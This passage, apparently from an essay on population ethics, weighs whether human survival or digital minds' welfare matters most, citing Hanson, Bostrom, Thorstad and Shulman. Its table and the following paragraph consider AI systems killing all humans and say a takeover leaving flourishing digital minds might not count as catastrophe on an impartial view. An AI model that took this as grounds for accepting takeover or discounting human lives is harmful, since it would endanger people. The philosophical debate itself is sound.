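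Someone who is partial to humans also needs to specify what they want for humans. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Econlib (2016), Hanson expects most humans to live far from the upload cities in comfortable retirement, supported by their investments. Bostrom considered a bleaker possibility, in which they barely get by on savings or state support and cannot afford most of the technology around them. *Superintelligence 18* finds this unlikely as long as humans own some capital, keep it safe from theft and don't have too many children. In either case, humans would survive but would not control the future or make up much of its population.

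On another view, what matters is whether our successors value the right things. This might matter because of the effects of their values. Greaves and MacAskill say that if a superintelligence ruled the world, its goals would considerably affect how good that world was. If it only wanted to build the grandest possible temples, its workers would have good lives only where that helped with the building. Our successors' values might instead matter apart from their effects. We might want our descendants to still care about friendship or justice for their own sake, as parents hope that their children will share their deepest convictions.

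Hanson advises caution about rejecting descendants on this second ground. Foragers despised how farmers lived, and farmers despised how people lived in industrial society, yet few of us think our ancestors should have prevented our existence. He asks people to learn how the inhabitants of a future would see their own lives, and what they would criticise in ours, before disowning them. He accepts that someone could do this and still reject them without being mistaken. The advice is most useful when the descendants have experiences, because a civilisation without experiences has no point of view to consider.

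The table compares the three answers. It assumes that those partial to humanity accept people who uploaded, but not designed minds, as fellow humans.

| What happens | Impartial total view | Partiality to humanity | Successors' values decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses to upload and lives well | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | No loss if their values survive the change |
| AI systems kill all humans, and their conscious workers live well | Small loss, or a gain | Nearly everything lost | Depends on what the systems care about |
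| AI systems kill all humans and feel nothing | Everything lost | Everything lost | Everything lost, if values need someone to enjoy them |
| Humans retire comfortably while vast numbers of digital minds suffer | Possibly worse than extinction | Much of the value secure | Bad, since someone tolerates the suffering |

On the impartial view, then, the value could be lost even if humans survive, and human extinction would not necessarily destroy it. This affects the last section's calculations about AI safety, because Greaves and MacAskill define a catastrophe as an event at least as bad as extinction. By impartial standards, a takeover that left behind a flourishing digital population might not qualify.

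### Digital safety before human welfare?

Thorstad argues that digital populations could be larger than human ones and more likely to approach their maximum size. On his account, people who value creating huge digital populations might therefore want to concentrate on developing digital minds and keeping them safe, "even at the expense of the safety and well-being of future human populations". He does not endorse this uncomfortable conclusion, and leaves readers to judge it.

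On the total view, with no constraints on how we may pursue the best outcome, a small increase in the chance of a large digital population can outweigh the lives of all future humans. If only 30 billion more humans will ever be born, raising the chance of a single century with 10¹⁴ good digital lives by one percentage point is worth 10¹² lives in expectation, more than thirty times as many. Even at 30% credence that digital minds are conscious, the expected gain is still ten times the number of future humans. Similar reasoning applies to human populations. Thorstad notes that if the human population is likely to stay far below what is possible, raising it could matter far more than protecting it from extinction.

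But the inference applies only when the two aims conflict, and for a long time they mostly won't. Until digital minds can build power stations and repair computers on their own, a catastrophe that ends humanity will end them too. Once they are self-sufficient, keeping humans alive would take such a small share of resources that sacrificing them would gain almost nothing. Conflict is most likely between these two stages, for example if a government must choose between funding hospitals and funding research into digital minds.

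Uncertainty about whether digital lives would be good is a stronger reply than uncertainty about whether they would be conscious. Someone who thinks average welfare is equally likely to be 5 or −5 should assign zero expected value to increasing the number of digital minds, however many there could be. She would have to make good lives more likely before trying to add more minds. Thorstad's own criticism of longtermist calculations gives another reason to hesitate, because if earlier authors overlooked three factors that changed their results by orders of magnitude, there may be others that no one has noticed.

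Moral uncertainty is also a reason not to devote everything to digital minds, at least if no single moral theory dominates. Shulman and Bostrom describe one method of handling this uncertainty that would devote everything to digital minds even if we thought this was probably wrong. Another would reserve something for existing humans even if we thought using it for digital minds was probably better. They find the second more plausible, and compare the result to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

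Someone who believes in rights can object to sacrificing humans for uploads even if all the factual uncertainties are resolved. Many deontological theories, which limit what we may do to people for the sake of better results, hold that giving away one's own property is admirable but not required, and that taking other people's is wrong. On these theories, no number of possible uploads would justify killing humans or seizing what they need to live. Minds that don't exist yet have no right to be created, so until uploads exist, only humans have rights in this conflict. Those rights protect people less against a government that funds digital research instead of hospitals, unless its citizens have a right to medical care.

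Once digital minds exist, they would have rights too, and as a majority of voters they could control taxes and property law. Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying could then be fair, because we would accept similar limits for ourselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would require parents to show first that they could support their children. Societies might also make anyone who copied themselves share one vote with their copies.
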